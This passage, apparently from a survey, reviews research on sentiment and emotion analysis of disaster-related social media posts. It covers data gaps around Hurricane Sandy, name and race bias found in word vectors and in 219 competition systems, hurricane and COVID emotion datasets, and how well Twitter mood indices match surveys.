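Meanwhile, Crawford and Megan Finn, who studies information during disasters, questioned whether such data could represent a disaster at all. *The limits of crisis data* (Crawford and Finn, 2015) uses Sandy and the Haiti earthquake as cases. Their objections concern who appears in the data, what period it covers, and whether the people in it agreed to be included.

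More tweets about Sandy came from Manhattan than from any other place. In the article that Allen quotes, Crawford explains this by the high level of smartphone ownership and Twitter use there, and warns that the number of tweets creates the illusion that Manhattan was the centre of the disaster. Shelton and colleagues, in *Mapping the data shadows of Hurricane Sandy*, use tweets from the New York area to argue that places on the edge of the city, such as Staten Island and the Bronx, are more likely to be overlooked than Manhattan and Brooklyn. Research can deepen the imbalance, as when Knox, Mazanec and colleagues (2016) chose Manhattan to look for a trend in the sentiment of tweets about Sandy.

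The best reply came from the damage study. Patrick Meier, an advocate of digital tools in humanitarian work, had heard for years that social media was untrustworthy and unrepresentative. On iRevolutions, he took the correlation with damage as proof that these limitations did not matter. His argument has some merit. If tweets had reflected only wealth and smartphones, they should not have tracked insurance claims and federal aid, and Kryvasheyeu and colleagues report checking their findings on a wide range of other disasters. They also used tweets per person, so Manhattan's large population could not dominate the result.

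Meier's conclusion still goes too far. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the team standardised the tweets by population, which corrects for how many people live in a place but not for how many of them use Twitter. Suppose two equally damaged districts have 10,000 residents each, with 2,000 Twitter users in the first and 500 in the second. If one user in ten posts about the damage, the first district produces 200 tweets and the second 50, so the second looks far less damaged. A correlation of 0.35 is compatible with many such districts. The relationship can hold on average across a region while the map fails for the places with the least access to other help.

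Correcting for Twitter use would help if the researcher knew how many people in each district normally post. The correction would also have to account for power cuts and dead phone networks, which stop regular users in the worst-hit streets from posting.

The second objection is that hashtag data covers too short a period. In *Critical Questions for Research into the Uses of Social Media*, Bruns (2013) reports a talk in which Finn observed that people traditionally define a disaster as an event. Many disaster researchers instead see it as a process, in which a storm meets social and economic conditions that existed long before. Hashtag data starts when people begin using the hashtag and ends when they lose interest. The collection that Neppalli and colleagues used stops two weeks after landfall, when many people had barely begun to repair their homes. Following the advice to watch for persistent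 activity extends the period a little, but it doesn't cover the years before the storm. A planner who wants to know why one district suffered more also needs housing and income records.

The third objection, about consent, would hold even if the data were representative. People in a crisis publish where they are, what they lack and who is missing, often to get help. Crawford and Finn accept that researchers can't always foresee the risks of reusing this information, and conclude that communities in a disaster "should not be further exposed to potential harm without their consent". They don't treat public posting as consent, since someone who tweets an address to a rescuer has not agreed to appear on a researcher's map.

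The strongest way to protect privacy is to publish only totals. The damage estimate needs only a count for each area, not anyone's words, so its risk is fairly low, though a total for a small area can still point to a household. Privacy is harder to protect in sentiment research, because people have to read and label real posts, and researchers print examples in their papers. Neppalli and colleagues replaced user names in some of their examples, but anyone can search for the text of a tweet. Totals alone do not work for urgency classification, because its purpose is to lead a responder to one particular person.

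## Names and gender: the test of 219 sentiment systems, 2016 to 2018

The word-count features in the Hurricane Sandy classifier covered only words that occurred in its few hundred labelled tweets. If "outage" wasn't in those tweets, it had no weight, however many people used it later. By the mid-2010s, developers commonly used word vectors, which let a classifier make a reasonable guess about words missing from its training examples. But the vectors also gave people's names sentiment values that nobody had chosen.

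### How a name acquires a feeling value

A word vector is a list of numbers, often 300, that a program computes from the words that appear near a given word. GloVe, a widely used set of vectors, is computed from counts of which words occur near each other in large collections of text. The version that Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan tested in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017) was computed from 840 billion words of web text and has vectors for 2.2 million different words. Words with similar neighbours get similar vectors, so "outage" and "blackout" should have similar vectors, and a classifier that has learned to treat "blackout" as negative will treat "outage" the same way.

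The words that appear near a name also shape its vector. If Jamel appears near words about arrests on web pages more often than Brad does, Jamel's vector will lie closer than Brad's to those words, and a classifier that scores "arrest" as negative will tend to score Jamel lower than Brad.

To find out whether this happens, Caliskan and colleagues adapted the Implicit Association Test, a psychological test from 1998 that times how quickly people pair words. In the original experiment, 26 people found it easier to pair European American names with pleasant words than African American names. Vectors have no reaction times, so the researchers used the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For each name w they calculated

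s(w) = average cosine with 25 pleasant words − average cosine with 25 unpleasant words

The pleasant words include "love" and "rainbow", and the unpleasant ones include "grief" and "prison". A name with average cosines of 0.15 and 0.10 would have an s of 0.05. The researchers did this for 32 European American and 32 African American names, then calculated an effect size:

d = (average s of the first list − average s of the second) ÷ standard deviation of s over all the names

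The result was 1.41 out of a maximum of 2. Splitting the 64 names at random into two lists would produce a gap this large only about once in 100 million tries. Comparing flowers with insects, which almost everyone finds less pleasant, gave 1.50.

This d measures how cleanly the two lists separate, not how much feeling the names carry. Average s values of 0.05 and 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.028 give a d of about 1.4, but so do averages of 0.005 and 0.001 with a standard deviation of 0.0028, and the effect on a sentiment score could be very different. The d may also be too high. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a 2019 proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that the test systematically overestimates bias.

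The racial gap does appear with other methods, though. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) replaced the short lists of pleasant and unpleasant words with the much longer emotion lists from LIWC, and European American names were again more positive. In *Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models*, Rozado (2020) tested seven sets of word vectors against 3,623 positive and negative words. In most of them, names popular among African Americans were nearer the negative words.

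The LIWC comparison found no clear difference in feeling between male and female names. In Rozado's study, positive words were more closely associated with general feminine words such as "woman" than with masculine ones such as "man", but first names were close to neutral in five of the seven sets. The vectors gave no reason to expect a sentiment program to score women as more negative.

In a 2016 draft of *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, Caliskan and colleagues worked out how the racial gap would affect sentiment analysis. They imagined a deliberately crude program that scores each word by its closeness to positive and negative words, then adds up the scores. If the program scored film reviews, replacing a European American name with an African American one would lower a review's score, so the names of actors and characters would affect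 a film's rating.

### An ordinary sentiment model that ranks names

In July 2017 Robyn Speer, a developer of the knowledge graph ConceptNet (a database of relations between words and ideas), built such a program and published the code in ConceptNet's *How to make a racist AI without really trying*. Speer took the easiest common option at every step:

1. Download GloVe vectors for 1.9 million words.
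2. Look up the vectors of the words on a standard list of positive and negative words.
3. Train a simple classifier on 90% of those words to tell positive vectors from negative ones.
4. Score every word in a sentence and take the average.

A word's score is the natural logarithm of the odds that it is positive, so a word with even odds scores 0. The classifier was right 95% of the time on the 10% of listed words held back for testing. It gave "low-cost" 9.2 and "totalitarian" −10.9, which seems sensible. It gave the sentence "this example is okay" 2.80 and "meh, this example sucks" −1.18. Speer then tested it on sentences that express no opinion.

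| Sentence | Score |
|---|---|
| Let's go get Italian food | 2.04 |
| Let's go get Chinese food | 1.41 |
| Let's go get Mexican food | 0.39 |
| My name is Emily | 2.23 |
| My name is Heather | 1.40 |
| My name is Yvette | 0.98 |
| My name is Shaniqua | −0.47 |

The scores of the sentences about Emily and Shaniqua differ by 2.70. The program averages the scores of four words, and three of those words are the same in both sentences, so the scores of the two names must differ by about 10.8. That is roughly the difference between the scores of "world-famous" (6.9) and "fragile" (−4.0).

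The classifier learned only from labeled opinion words, not names, but it applied what it learned to names through their word vectors. Adding 800 neutral words to the training examples made little difference. A pure word list such as VADER avoids this problem because a name not on the list cannot change the total score.

Speer then scored four lists of names typical of white, Black, Hispanic, and Arab or Muslim people. Of these names, 153 had vectors. The F-value in the table is the variation between the four groups divided by the variation within them. It would be around 1 if the groups did not differ.

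| Vectors | Accuracy on opinion words | F-value for names |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe (web pages) | 95.0% | 13.0 |
| word2vec (Google News) | 94.3% | 15.6 |
| ConceptNet Numberbatch | 97.5% | 3.8 |

Training on news instead of the open web did not help. Numberbatch, Speer's own set of word vectors, includes a step that removes some of the differences between groups. It cut the F-value by more than two-thirds but did not eliminate the gap. Speer concluded that there is no trade-off between fairness and accuracy. Caliskan and colleagues had argued the opposite in their draft, expecting that removing prejudice from vectors would also remove meaning and reduce accuracy. The comparison doesn't settle the matter. Numberbatch was more accurate, but it also draws on ConceptNet's knowledge graph, which could account for the improvement by itself.

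Some readers objected that no serious developer builds classifiers this way. Speer replied in August with ConceptNet's *You weren't supposed to actually implement it, Google* (2017), about Perspective, a service from an offshoot of Google that rates how "toxic" a comment is likely to seem. Perspective gave "Hello, my name is Emily" a 4% chance of being toxic and the same sentence with "Shaniqua" 21%. Speer had assumed that Perspective used word2vec. ConceptNet published a correction in April 2018 saying that it did not, though Speer maintained that it had picked up the same biases. Toxicity is not quite the same as sentiment, and a handful of sentences from one service could not show how common the problem was among sentiment systems.

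### Building the Equity Evaluation Corpus

Kiritchenko and Mohammad could test this because they helped run SemEval-2018 Task 1, a competition in which teams from around the world built programs to score English tweets from 0 to 1 for anger, fear, joy, sadness or valence. The organisers' examples of anger include a complaint about a stolen photo, scored 0.56, and a furious one about a dented car, scored 0.83.

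The teams had to run the same program on the ordinary test tweets and on a second set of sentences of unknown origin. They learned the purpose of the second set only after the competition, so nobody could adjust a program to pass. Fifty teams took part in the five English tasks and submitted 219 sets of scores. Each set counts as one system, so a team that entered all five tasks counts five times, and the 219 systems are not fully independent.

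The mystery sentences were the Equity Evaluation Corpus. Kiritchenko and Mohammad considered using real sentences but wrote eleven templates instead. According to their slides, real sentences were difficult to use because changing a name often means changing pronouns too, many names in tweets belong to celebrities, and one sentence may express several emotions towards several people.

Seven templates have a blank for a person and another for an emotion word, for example "[Person] feels [angry]" and "The conversation with [person] was [heartbreaking]". The other four have no emotion word, for example "I saw [person] in the market". Sixty terms fill the person blank. Forty are first names from the lists that Caliskan and colleagues used, ten each for African American women, African American men, European American women and European American men. The other twenty are matching pairs such as "my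 sister" and "my brother". Each of the seven emotional templates takes 20 emotion words, five each for anger, fear, joy and sadness, from a thesaurus. That gives:

- 60 person terms × 20 emotion words × 7 templates = 8,400 sentences
- 60 person terms × 4 neutral templates = 240 sentences

The total is 8,640.

### Pairs and the test for bias

The blank for a person appears in 144 contexts, made up of 20 emotion words in each of seven templates and the four neutral sentences. For gender, Kiritchenko and Mohammad made 11 comparisons in each context, for a total of 1,584 pairs. Ten compared a female phrase with its male counterpart, such as "my mom" with "my dad", and the eleventh compared the average score for the 20 female names with the average for the 20 male names. For race, they made one comparison per context, between the average scores for the 20 African American names and the 20 European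 American names, for a total of 144 pairs.

They then applied a paired t-test to each submission:

t = average gap ÷ (standard deviation of the gaps ÷ √number of pairs)

Suppose a program scores the female sentence 0.005 higher on average, and the gaps have a standard deviation of 0.03. With 1,584 pairs, t is 0.005 ÷ (0.03 ÷ 39.8), or about 6.6. Such an average gap is tiny but very unlikely to arise by chance.

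Testing 219 submissions for both gender and race bias takes 438 tests. At the usual significance cut-off of 0.05, about 22 of them would give false positives even if no system were biased. Kiritchenko and Mohammad therefore divided the cut-off by 438, to about 0.00011, which requires a t-statistic of roughly 3.9 for gender. This keeps the chance of even one false positive to at most 5%.

The correction accounts for the number of tests but not for repeated comparisons. The t-test treats the pairs as independent, although the same eleven comparisons recur in all 144 contexts. If a program scores "my mom" slightly higher than "my dad", that difference can show up 144 times. The test is therefore better evidence about these particular words than about gender or race words in general.

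### Results for 219 submissions

The table shows how many submissions gave significantly higher scores to each group. The rest showed no significant difference.

| Task | Submissions | Female higher | Male higher | African American higher | European American higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 46 | 21 | 13 | 28 | 7 |
| Fear | 46 | 12 | 23 | 29 | 12 |
| Joy | 45 | 25 | 8 | 7 | 30 |
| Sadness | 46 | 18 | 16 | 35 | 5 |
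| Valence | 36 | 22 | 9 | 4 | 29 |

Depending on the task, roughly 75% to 86% of submissions consistently favoured one gender. Race differences appeared in 186 of the 219 submissions (85%).

Most programs scored sentences with African American names as angrier, more fearful and sadder, and sentences with European American names as more joyful and more positive. In total, 151 submissions leaned this way and 35 leaned the other way. The 2016 draft had predicted this pattern, which now appeared in programs that many different teams had built to win a competition.

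Sentences about women tended to get higher scores for anger and joy, and sentences about men for fear, while sadness was nearly even. Kiritchenko and Mohammad connect this with stereotypes of women as more emotional and of situations involving men as more frightening. But 22 of the 36 valence programs scored the sentences about women as more positive, so the results don't show a general bias against women. The valence result fits Rozado's later finding that positive words lie nearer to feminine ones.

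### Small average gaps

Among systems with a significant bias, the average gap was small, at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the 29 valence systems that gave higher scores to European American names, the gap averaged 0.011 in the pairs where those names scored higher. For the 35 sadness systems that gave higher scores to African American names, it averaged 0.012.

The largest gap that Kiritchenko and Mohammad report for a single pair is 0.34, enough for one word to move a tweet from mildly to strongly positive. This figure seems to exclude the weakest program on the emotion tasks, whose gaps ranged from −1 to 1 and which they omitted from their plots.

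The race gaps look smaller than the gender gaps partly because of the test's design. Averaging over 20 names hides the differences between individual names, while most of the gender pairs compare one phrase with another. A real post usually contains only one name, and Speer's results for Heather and Emily show that two names from the same group can differ considerably.

Statistical significance also depends on the number of pairs. Kiritchenko and Mohammad repeated the gender test on only the four neutral templates, which give 44 pairs. On these, 29 of the 219 submissions showed a significant bias, compared with 167 on the full set. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 0.03, the average gap must reach about 0.003 to be significant over 1,584 pairs, but about 0.019 over 44. The gaps tended to be larger in the neutral sentences, though, perhaps because a name or gender word has more influence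 when the sentence has no emotion word. The five valence programs with a significant bias on these sentences all favoured women, by an average of 0.039 in the pairs where the female sentence scored higher.

The share of biased systems is therefore a poor guide to harm. Kiritchenko and Mohammad say that the effect of a consistent gap below 0.03 depends on the application, but they did not measure that effect in any application. A mood index over thousands of posts, many of which name nobody, would dilute the gap. They also note that the gap may be larger in real sentences, which can contain several gendered words, than in sentences where only one word changes.

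### Weak systems and unbiased results

Most of the systems with no significant gender bias did poorly on the ordinary test tweets. Among the top five systems in each task, only three in the anger task and one each in the joy and sadness tasks showed no such bias. These results do not show that accuracy causes bias, or that the weak systems ignored gender.

On the anger task, the 12 submissions without a significant gender bias had average gaps of 0.042 in the pairs that favoured women and 0.043 in the pairs that favoured men, about twice the gaps in the submissions with a significant bias. Changing the gender word moved the scores of these 12 in both directions, so the gaps cancelled out. In the earlier t-test example, doubling the standard deviation of the gaps to 0.06 halves t to 3.3, so the same average bias of 0.005 is no longer significant.

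A passing result can therefore mean either that a program is insensitive to gender words or that it is erratic, and an erratic program could still score an individual post badly. On the valence task, the top ten or fifteen programs tended to be steadier, with narrower ranges of gaps than lower-ranked programs, but their remaining bias was more likely to lean consistently to one side.

### Where the bias came from

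Kiritchenko and Mohammad also tested a simple baseline, a support vector machine that used only the individual words in the training tweets, with no word vectors or outside lexicons. Its gender gaps were small, and within any one task the highest and lowest differed by 0.09 to 0.2, compared with up to 0.57 for some submissions. Since the baseline had no other source of information, its bias must have come from the training tweets. The organisers had used a standard method to collect these, searching Twitter for emotion words and having people label the results, and some gendered words evidently appeared more often in tweets with certain labels.

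The baseline provides much less evidence about race. Its race gaps covered a range of less than 0.002. It gave European American names higher scores on all four emotions and African American names higher scores on valence, the opposite of most submissions on every task except joy. The gaps were probably small because few of the 40 names occur in the training tweets, and words absent from those tweets have no weight.

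This suggests that the racial pattern in the other submissions came mainly from outside resources. Many teams used existing lexicons or neural networks already trained on large amounts of text, and the names came from the same lists that had shown a gap in word vectors. The evidence is circumstantial because Kiritchenko and Mohammad did not have enough information about each team's resources to trace the cause. A proper test would train the same program with and without the vectors. They also warn that different methods can amplify, reverse or mask a bias in the training data.

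### Limits of the corpus

The corpus uses American first names to represent two races and two genders. Kiritchenko and Mohammad planned to add country names, professions, other races, and transgender and non-binary people. Names are an imperfect stand-in for race, since they may also suggest a person's age or class. Rozado found that word vectors placed working-class terms nearer to negative words, so class could explain part of a gap in scores between two lists of names.

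The sentences have no gold labels, which are scores from human readers. The test can therefore show that a program rates "Latisha feels sad" and "Melanie feels sad" differently, but not which score is closer to what readers perceive. Human labels might have contained the same gap, because the people who took the Implicit Association Test reacted differently to the two groups of names. Requiring the two sentences to score equally is a judgment about how a program should behave, and a reasonable one, since only the names differ.

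Simple templates are also very different from real posts, and later researchers disputed how much such tests reveal. Kiritchenko and Mohammad themselves warned that developers could circumvent any test of this kind. A program that replaced every first name with "someone" would show no race gap on the corpus but could still score a post about Mexican food lower than one about Italian food.

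## Emotion models in hurricanes and the pandemic, compared with surveys, 2017 to 2023

Word vectors have another weakness besides the positive or negative associations they give people's names. Each word has a single list of numbers, so "relief" has the same vector in "relief trucks never came" as in "what a relief, Mum is home". BERT, a neural network that Google researchers released in 2018, computes a new vector each time a word appears, taking the surrounding words into account.

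BERT first learns from unlabelled text, in a stage called pre-training. Researchers hide some words, and BERT adjusts its internal numbers until it predicts them well. To predict "trucks" in "relief trucks never came", it has to use the words on both sides. It then learns from labelled texts, in a stage called fine-tuning.

Over the same years, disaster researchers moved from positive and negative labels to named emotions. The emotion classifier for Hurricane Sandy had four classes. Newer datasets had eight or more, and so needed many more labelled posts.

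### Fifteen thousand hurricane tweets

The largest of these hurricane datasets was HurricaneEmo, for which Desai and colleagues collected 5,000 tweets each from Harvey, Irma and Maria. They kept only tweets with at least one word from EmoLex, a list of 14,182 words that people associate with emotions, because random tweets included too many news snippets. Five paid workers labelled each tweet and could choose several emotions from a list of 24.

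The list comes from the psychologist Robert Plutchik, who arranged emotions on a wheel in eight groups of three, such as annoyance, anger and rage. Similar groups are next to each other, and opposites such as joy and sadness face each other.

To measure how far the workers agreed, Desai and colleagues placed the eight groups 45 degrees apart and calculated

agreement = 1 − (angle between the two choices ÷ 180)

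Two choices score 1 if they come from the same group, 0.75 if they come from neighbouring groups and 0 if they come from opposite groups. If a worker chose several emotions, the measure compares each one with the other worker's closest choice and takes the average. After the team removed workers who scored 55 or less on a scale of 0 to 100, the scores were 65.7 for Harvey, 67.3 for Maria and 70.3 for Irma. The team calls this moderate agreement, but the scores show less agreement than they seem to, because two people who each picked a group at random would average 50.

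The researchers then trained programs to answer a yes-or-no question for each of the eight groups, such as whether a tweet expresses anger.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neural network reading short runs of words | 48.8% |
| Simple classifier on averaged word vectors | 52.5% |
| BERT | 64.1% |
| BERT with extra pre-training on unlabelled hurricane tweets | 68.2% |

The older methods did about as well as a coin toss. The extra pre-training helped because it let BERT learn how people write about hurricanes without anyone labelling more tweets.

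The test for "optimism", one of eight, was close to meaningless. All six programs that the team first tried scored between 74.3% and 75.0% on it. This test set contains nearly the whole collection, so there were probably too few tweets without the label to balance those with it, and a program could reach about 75% by always answering yes. The name is also misleading. The dataset's "optimism" group contains vigilance, anticipation and interest, so someone nervously watching the forecast counts as optimistic. Desai and colleagues conclude that people tend to post more optimistic content during hurricanes, which sounds more cheerful than the labels justify.

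They also read 200 of BERT's mistakes. In 45%, BERT relied on surface cues. For example, it treated the exclamation marks in a worried message telling everyone to be safe as positive. In another 24%, it lacked context, often because the tweet commented on an event or a link. In 15%, the mention of a person or organisation misled it. It labelled a plain New York Times report about Mexican aid as aggressive, probably because most tweets in the collection that mention the newspaper are hostile to it. First names had picked up emotional associations from web text in much the same way, but here the source was the disaster tweets themselves.

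### From hurricanes to the pandemic

A labelled dataset takes time to build, so responders in a new disaster would have to start with a classifier trained on an old one. Sosea, Pham and colleagues (2021) tested how well this works in *Emotion analysis and detection during COVID-19*. Their dataset, CovidEmo, covers January 2020 to June 2021, with about 158 tweets from each month. They kept a label only if at least two workers chose it, which left 2,847 of the 5,500 tweets sent out for labelling. Agreement was 84, but they had admitted only workers who passed a test and removed those who often disagreed with the rest.

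From the first quarter of 2020 to the second, fear fell by 10 percentage points and sadness rose by 12. With about 470 tweets per quarter, sampling error could produce a change of around six points, so both shifts are probably real. The sample includes only tweets that contain an emotion word and on which readers agreed, so it may not be typical of all tweets about the pandemic.

Models trained on GoEmotions, a set of ordinary Reddit comments, had an average F1 score of about 0.64 on CovidEmo, while models trained on the hurricane tweets in HurricaneEmo scored 0.41 to 0.44. Sosea and colleagues had expected the hurricane data to suit the pandemic better. A method that only looked up words in EmoLex, with no training, scored 0.50.

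The researchers attribute this to vocabulary. Pandemic tweets were about schools, elections and governments, and their wording was more similar to that of the Reddit comments (0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1) than to that of hurricane tweets (0.24). Another possible reason is that BERT had learned the hurricane labels poorly, so it had less to transfer. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

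Classifiers trained early in the pandemic also did worse on later tweets. Sosea and colleagues tested two models on tweets from the last six months. The model trained on tweets from the same months scored 0.633, and the one trained on the first six months scored 0.600. Nearly all of the loss was in a few emotions. The score for anticipation fell from 0.63 to 0.49 because people in 2021 were waiting for different things, while the score for fear barely changed.

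They recovered about half of the loss with noisy student training. One model guesses labels for new, unlabelled tweets, and a second model learns from these guesses and the old labelled tweets, with random noise added to keep it from copying the first model's mistakes. Unlabelled tweets are easy to get because people post so many during a disaster.

### Happier words in less happy counties

All the scores so far compare a program with people who read the tweets. A mood index is supposed to show how residents feel, so several teams compared such indices with surveys. They report the correlation r, which runs from −1 to 1 and is negative when one measure tends to fall as the other rises. Correlation does not measure whether an index gets the size of a change right, so an index that shows a 30-point rise as 16.5 points can still have a correlation of 1.

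The largest study across places, *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter* (Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues, 2020), compared more than a billion tweets from 1,208 American counties with 1.73 million answers to Gallup surveys from 2009 to 2015. Scores from two popular word lists tended to be higher in counties that reported lower life satisfaction. The correlation was −0.21 for LIWC's positive words and −0.27 for LabMT, which rates 10,000 common words from sad to happy. LIWC's negative words were, as expected, more common in counties that reported lower life satisfaction.

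Three very common words, "lol", "love" and "good", caused most of the problem. They made up about a quarter of all the positive words LIWC counted, and people used them more in poorer and less happy counties. Removing them changed LIWC's correlation with happiness from −0.13 to 0.13, but the researchers chose the words after seeing the survey results, so the gain might be smaller on new data. Some negative words, including "frustrating" and "critical" (the word from the September 11 pager alerts), appeared more often in happier counties, probably because older and better-educated people use them.

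Programs trained directly on the survey answers did much better, with correlations from 0.51 to 0.64. But they may have learned to recognise wealth. Words such as "taxes" and "mortgages" helped predict well-being, and a county's income and education alone had a correlation of 0.59 with life satisfaction. When Jaidka and colleagues controlled for income and education, most of the links between language and well-being shrank considerably. A program that recognises wealthy counties will rate them as happier both before and after a flood, so it can't show an office where morale has collapsed.

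None of the methods predicted worry well, though an emergency office would probably want to know about worry more than about life satisfaction.

### A country followed week by week

Emotion models matched surveys better in comparisons over time. In *Social media emotion macroscopes reflect emotional experiences in society at large*, Garcia, Pellert and colleagues (2021) compared 1.5 billion British tweets with a weekly YouGov survey of about 2,000 people. They publicly registered their hypotheses for the word lists in October 2020, then tested those hypotheses on the earlier data and the following eight months. They also used a neural classifier trained on emotion labels from the 2018 competition in which Kiritchenko and Mohammad found gaps in scores between names.

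| Survey answer | Twitter measure | r, to October 2020 | r, November 2020 to June 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sad | LIWC sadness words | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Sad | Neural classifier | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Scared | LIWC anxiety words | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| Scared | Neural classifier | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Happy | LIWC positive words | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Happy | Neural classifier | 0.58 | 0.55 |

Sadness tracked the survey in both periods. Fear tracked it closely while the data included the huge spike at the start of the pandemic, and much less closely afterwards. The classifier's result of 0.30 could be due to chance. The word list failed to track happiness, but the classifier, which looked specifically for joy, did reasonably well.

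These figures depend on a correction for gender. Men posted 63.9% of the tweets whose author's gender was known, so Garcia and colleagues calculated each measure separately for men and women and averaged the two. If 4% of men's tweets and 8% of women's expressed fear, the uncorrected figure would be 5.4% and the corrected one 6%. Without the correction, the later correlation for fear falls to 0.26 with the word list and to 0.02 with the classifier.

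The team also counted direct statements such as "I am sad" for all twelve emotions in the survey. The counts correlated well with the survey results for scared (0.75) and frustrated (0.61), moderately for stressed and bored, and poorly for sad (0.24). Some emotions were too rare to measure, such as apathetic, with only seven tweets a week. The correlation for lonely was −0.12, perhaps because the loneliest people don't say that they are lonely. Rarity can't explain this result, since about as many people tweeted that they were lonely as that they were frustrated.

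Twitter users are not typical of the British population, so it is surprising that they match a representative survey at all. Garcia and colleagues suggest that people also tweet about the feelings of others, such as a frightened parent. Words like "she" and "they" appeared in 29.3% of tweets with anxiety words and 16.7% of those without. A check for people mentioned by name gives weaker support, finding them in 37.5% of the anxious tweets and 36.4% of the rest.

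An even closer match came from Austria, where for 20 days in November 2020 the newspaper *Der Standard* asked its online readers how they felt and received 268,128 answers. In *Validating daily social media macroscopes of emotions*, Pellert, Metzler and colleagues (2022) compared the daily share of good moods with the tone of posts in the newspaper's forum and found a correlation of 0.93. The tone of the posts also accounted for 70% of the variation in day-to-day changes in mood, so a slow trend common to both can't be the whole explanation. For Austrian tweets the correlation was 0.63, or 0.90 if the researchers assumed that Twitter lagged by a day, an adjustment they made after seeing the data.

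Forum users and survey respondents were reading the same news on the same site, so this was an easy test. Even so, the negative word list in the German version of LIWC failed on forum posts, where its correlation with the survey was 0.03, though it worked on Twitter. Forum users wrote more in Austrian dialect, and Pellert and colleagues suspect that the list lacks dialect words people often use to swear and complain.

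### Why time is easier than place

These results fit the formula for a mood index. Within one country, the people who post and the way they write change slowly, so the classifier's errors stay roughly constant from week to week and preserve the curve's rises and falls. Counties differ in age, income and dialect, so the classifier's errors also differ from county to county.

For the same reason, mention bias would distort a curve most if a disaster struck one group's neighbourhood and that group's names suddenly appeared in many more posts.

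The results for Britain and Austria also come from posts on all topics, whereas disaster studies usually collect posts by keyword. In *Social Media Insights Into US Mental Health During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, VADER scores for early 2020 rose in American tweets about COVID-19 but fell in the complete recent timelines of individual users, so a researcher with only the keyword collection would have reported that the mood was improving.

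Weekly averages are also unreliable for places with few users. Mangalik, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2024), in *Robust language-based mental health assessments in time and space through social media*, found that a reliable weekly score for an American county requires at least 200 different users. In a set of about a billion tweets, 366 of the country's more than 3,000 counties met this threshold. Nationally, their weekly anxiety scores correlated with worry in a Gallup survey at 0.67, and their depression scores correlated with sadness at 0.34.

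### Measuring how fast a community recovers

Some researchers use mood curves to measure how long a community takes to recover. *Quantifying societal emotional resilience to natural disasters from geo-located social media content* follows tweets from Houston during Harvey, Florida during Irma, and the Carolinas during Florence and Dorian. Krishna Bathina, Marijn ten Thij and Johan Bollen scored each tweet with VADER, averaged the scores over 12-hour periods, and fitted one curve to the fall in sentiment and another to the recovery. Both curves have the form

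E = a × e^(bt) + c

Here E is the expected sentiment, t is the time in days, c is the level at which the curve flattens out, and b sets how quickly it gets there. The half-life, the time it takes for half of the remaining drop to disappear, is 0.69 divided by the size of b. For Harvey, b was −0.77, so the half-life was 0.9 days and about 94% of the drop was gone in under four days. The half-lives for the four storms ranged from 0.5 to 1.3 days, and sentiment usually returned to normal within one to two weeks.

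The drop itself is convincing because sentiment fell in all four regions where the hurricane made landfall, but not in Florida, which Dorian only skimmed, or in Alabama, where President Trump had wrongly predicted it would hit. The recovery curve also flattens close to the level before the storm. But the samples were very uneven, with 823,537 tweets for Irma and only 7,921 for Dorian in the Carolinas. The Carolinas also had the largest drop and by far the worst-fitting curves.

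Part of the drop may reflect what people were writing about, including official alerts they passed on. VADER's word list omits "storm" and "flood" but includes "warning", which became the most distinctive listed word during Florence.

About eight days after landfall, sentiment rose significantly above the comparison level, which the study attributes to emotional resilience. The comparison method could also produce this result. The researchers compared each day's tweets with tweets from the same weekday in the previous 28 days. Eight days after landfall, one of those four earlier days is the day after landfall, when sentiment was very low. If the other three days averaged 0.10 and the day after landfall was −0.10, the comparison level would be 0.05, and an ordinary day at 0.10 would appear unusually positive.

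Even a real return to baseline does not mean that people have recovered. The study cites earlier research that found people needed 16 months to recover from the strain of a natural disaster. Bathina and colleagues suggest that quick relief and slower reflection are different kinds of thinking. A simpler explanation is that most people in a region go back to tweeting about football and work while some are still living in damaged houses. If 10% of users stay 0.30 below their usual level and everyone else returns to normal, the average falls by only 0.03. Power cuts may also keep affected people from tweeting, and Irma left about 73% of Florida without electricity.

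The half-life therefore measures how quickly a region's public conversation returns to its usual tone. It may help an office decide when to stop sending reassuring messages, but an office that used it to decide when to end counselling would stop far too early. The four storms also do not show that one community is more resilient than another, because both the storms and the places differed.

### Critics of emotion mining

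Shapouri and colleagues argue that disaster researchers have adopted new techniques quickly while ignoring what psychologists know about emotion. For example, they say researchers choose emotion categories arbitrarily. A study of a Chinese earthquake sorted posts into positive, neutral, angry, anxious, fearful and sad, while a study of Japanese earthquakes used pleasure, enjoyment, anger and sadness, so nobody can combine the results. Shapouri and colleagues recommend established theories of emotion, including those that place feelings on continuous scales such as pleasantness and excitement.

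The survey comparisons support this complaint. In Britain, a classifier for joy tracked the survey results but a broad category of positive words did not, and the results for loneliness were quite different from those for fear. But using an established scheme is not enough. HurricaneEmo and CovidEmo both use Plutchik's wheel, but they name and label the groups differently, and models trained on one did badly on the other.

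Shapouri and colleagues also object that a small number of heavy users and people from affluent areas distort the averages. The British results largely resolve this concern for national trends but not for a single town, because the national totals followed a representative survey once the researchers weighted men and women equally. When Jaidka and colleagues reweighted their data by age, gender, income and education, the results for counties barely changed, so adjusting for who posts was not enough to correct the word lists.

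The critics' call for replication and for publishing null results has had some effect. Garcia and colleagues announced their hypotheses in advance and reported that the one about positive words had failed. Pellert and colleagues also registered their Twitter test before running it.

Two of the objections remain open. Emotional posts may spread false rumours, and no survey comparison tested how such rumours affect the totals. Removing influential accounts isn't an obvious remedy, since the Austrian correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.71 when the researchers raised the follower limit from 5,000 to 100,000. Comparisons between cultures are also scarce. *Tracking collective emotions in 16 countries during COVID-19* counts LIWC's anxiety words in each country and relies on earlier studies to validate the method, but the German negative list failed, which shows that a method can work in one setting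 and not in another.

None of these comparisons focuses on one town in the days after a hurricane or flood, a gap that Shapouri and colleagues don't mention. Testing an index there would mean asking a few hundred residents how they feel, including some without power or a phone signal, and comparing their answers with that week's posts.

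## Urgent posts, missing voices and the first fairness warnings, 2017 to 2023

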